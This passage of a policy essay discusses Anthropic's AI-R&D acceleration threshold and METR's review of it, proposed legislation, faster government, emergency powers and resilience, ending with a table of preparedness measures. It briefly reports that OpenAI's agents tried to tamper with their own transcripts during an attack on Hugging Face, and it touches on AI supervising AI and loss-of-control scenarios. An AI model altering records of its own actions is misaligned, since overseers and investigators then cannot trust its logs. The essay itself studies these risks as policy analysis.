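Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the trigger applies if the company builds a model that replaces all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI, provided that further acceleration seems likely.

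Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. In February it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It then changed the threshold before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

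METR reviewed that judgement in November with access to the private version of the report. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

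The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of AI progress, including METR's. The result therefore depends largely on who makes the judgement and what they do when they are unsure.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest released model had not met the threshold. If the July models had met it, the declaration came at least 118 days late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

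Anthropic planned to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also planned stronger security, more thorough tests of whether its models behave as intended, and a better way to find flaws in its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that last goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, so at least this preparation was ready by the time the company needed it.

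However, meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", and its policy lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't promise to follow alone. On 30 November it also announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety, so the delay is weak evidence that the trigger worked.

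In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act early if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic's declaration doesn't exactly fit either prediction, because the company announced that it had met the threshold before it thought any released model had done so. But he is right that a company applying its own rule can always override it with its own judgement.

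A law could give that duty to someone else. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants legislation to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. This would supply what Anthropic's trigger lacks, but regulators would still have to measure the acceleration.

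### Faster government and its risks

Chan and colleagues' third priority is to help society adapt, partly by making institutions respond faster. Governments could use AI to sort incident reports, check a draft law for conflicts with existing ones, or summarise thousands of replies to a public consultation. Such tools can remove only some delays. In the Australian Medicare case, for example, most of the delay came before OpenAI sent its warning, so software that read the agency's inbox would have helped only slightly.

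AI tools could also make a government dependent on the systems it is trying to regulate. If a regulator uses a company's model to review that company's safety records, the company could withdraw the model, or the model could overlook the same problems that the company missed. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of using AI to supervise AI reliably. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the records an investigator would use. A regulator could reduce these risks by running models from several developers on its own computers, testing them on cases with known answers, and keeping enough skilled staff to work without them.

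Emergency plans don't need advanced technology. Chan and colleagues suggest plans for sudden unemployment, international instability and loss of control over an AI system. A useful plan would specify who can order a data centre to stop a job, which officials must be told within the hour, and how to pay people whose work has disappeared.

War games can reveal problems with a plan while there is still time to correct them. The research organisation RAND and the AI Futures Project have run exercises about advanced AI. But an exercise helps only if somebody acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of a flu pandemic. Officials were confused about which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. The same problems appeared when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

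Governments can also abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency that justified them. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A legislature can reduce these risks by giving each power an expiry date, requiring a new vote to extend it, and letting courts review how officials use it.

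If governments replace officials with AI, they also lose a protection against unlawful orders. A leader today needs many officials to carry out such an order, and some may refuse. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law and publishing information about how those systems are meant to behave. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI tools good enough to detect and challenge abuses.

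Legislators who write a rule years in advance may choose an indicator that later becomes meaningless, as could happen with the EU's threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. They can let a regulator update the technical details, but that gives the regulator more of the discretion that a preset trigger is supposed to limit. It is therefore safer to tie uncertain indicators to cheap, reversible responses, such as extra inspections, and to require stronger evidence before stopping research.

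### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, instead recommend that governments avoid drastic measures based on uncertain forecasts and concentrate on resilience. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Building it means repairing vulnerable computer systems, hiring technical experts in government, protecting whistleblowers and a free press, and preparing for epidemics.

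A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent. Its managers can justify paying for backups without knowing when or whether superhuman AI will arrive, and the money isn't wasted if AI progress stops. Chan and colleagues also support defences of this kind, including better treatments for engineered diseases.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' systems. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But wider access also gives attackers better tools, so it improves resilience only if defenders use those tools at least as well as attackers do.

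Resilience takes years to build, and many of the most vulnerable organisations have the least money. It also works best when harm is local and people can recover from it. Backups and vaccines would do little to restore human control if a far more capable system had already taken it, so people who think such a takeover is likely have good reason to want limits on development as well.

The best measures to start with make sense under several views of the future. The table compares slow adoption, rapid but steady progress, and an intelligence explosion that takes months. In Vinge's hard takeoff, which would last hours or days, only safeguards already in operation could help, because officials would have no time to use a reserve power.

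| Measure | Slow adoption | Rapid, steady progress | Explosion over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair weak computer systems and prepare for epidemics | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the work is finished beforehand |
| Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require reports on automated AI research | Yes, to check that progress is manageable | Yes | Yes, as the main source of warning |
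| Give government staff AI tools | Yes, for ordinary efficiency | Yes | Yes, if staff can check the results |
| Write emergency plans and run war games | Yes, because they are cheap | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare payments for sudden mass unemployment | Existing benefits may be enough | Yes | Yes |
| Station independent evaluators inside AI companies | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Develop ways to verify international limits | Low priority | Yes | Yes, before anyone needs them |
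| Create a reserve power to pause AI research | No | Yes, with an expiry date and court review | Yes |
| Limit the speed of self-improvement | No | Only if safety work falls behind | Yes |
| Agree early on sharing power and the status of digital minds | Can wait | Begin discussions | Yes, before the opportunity passes |
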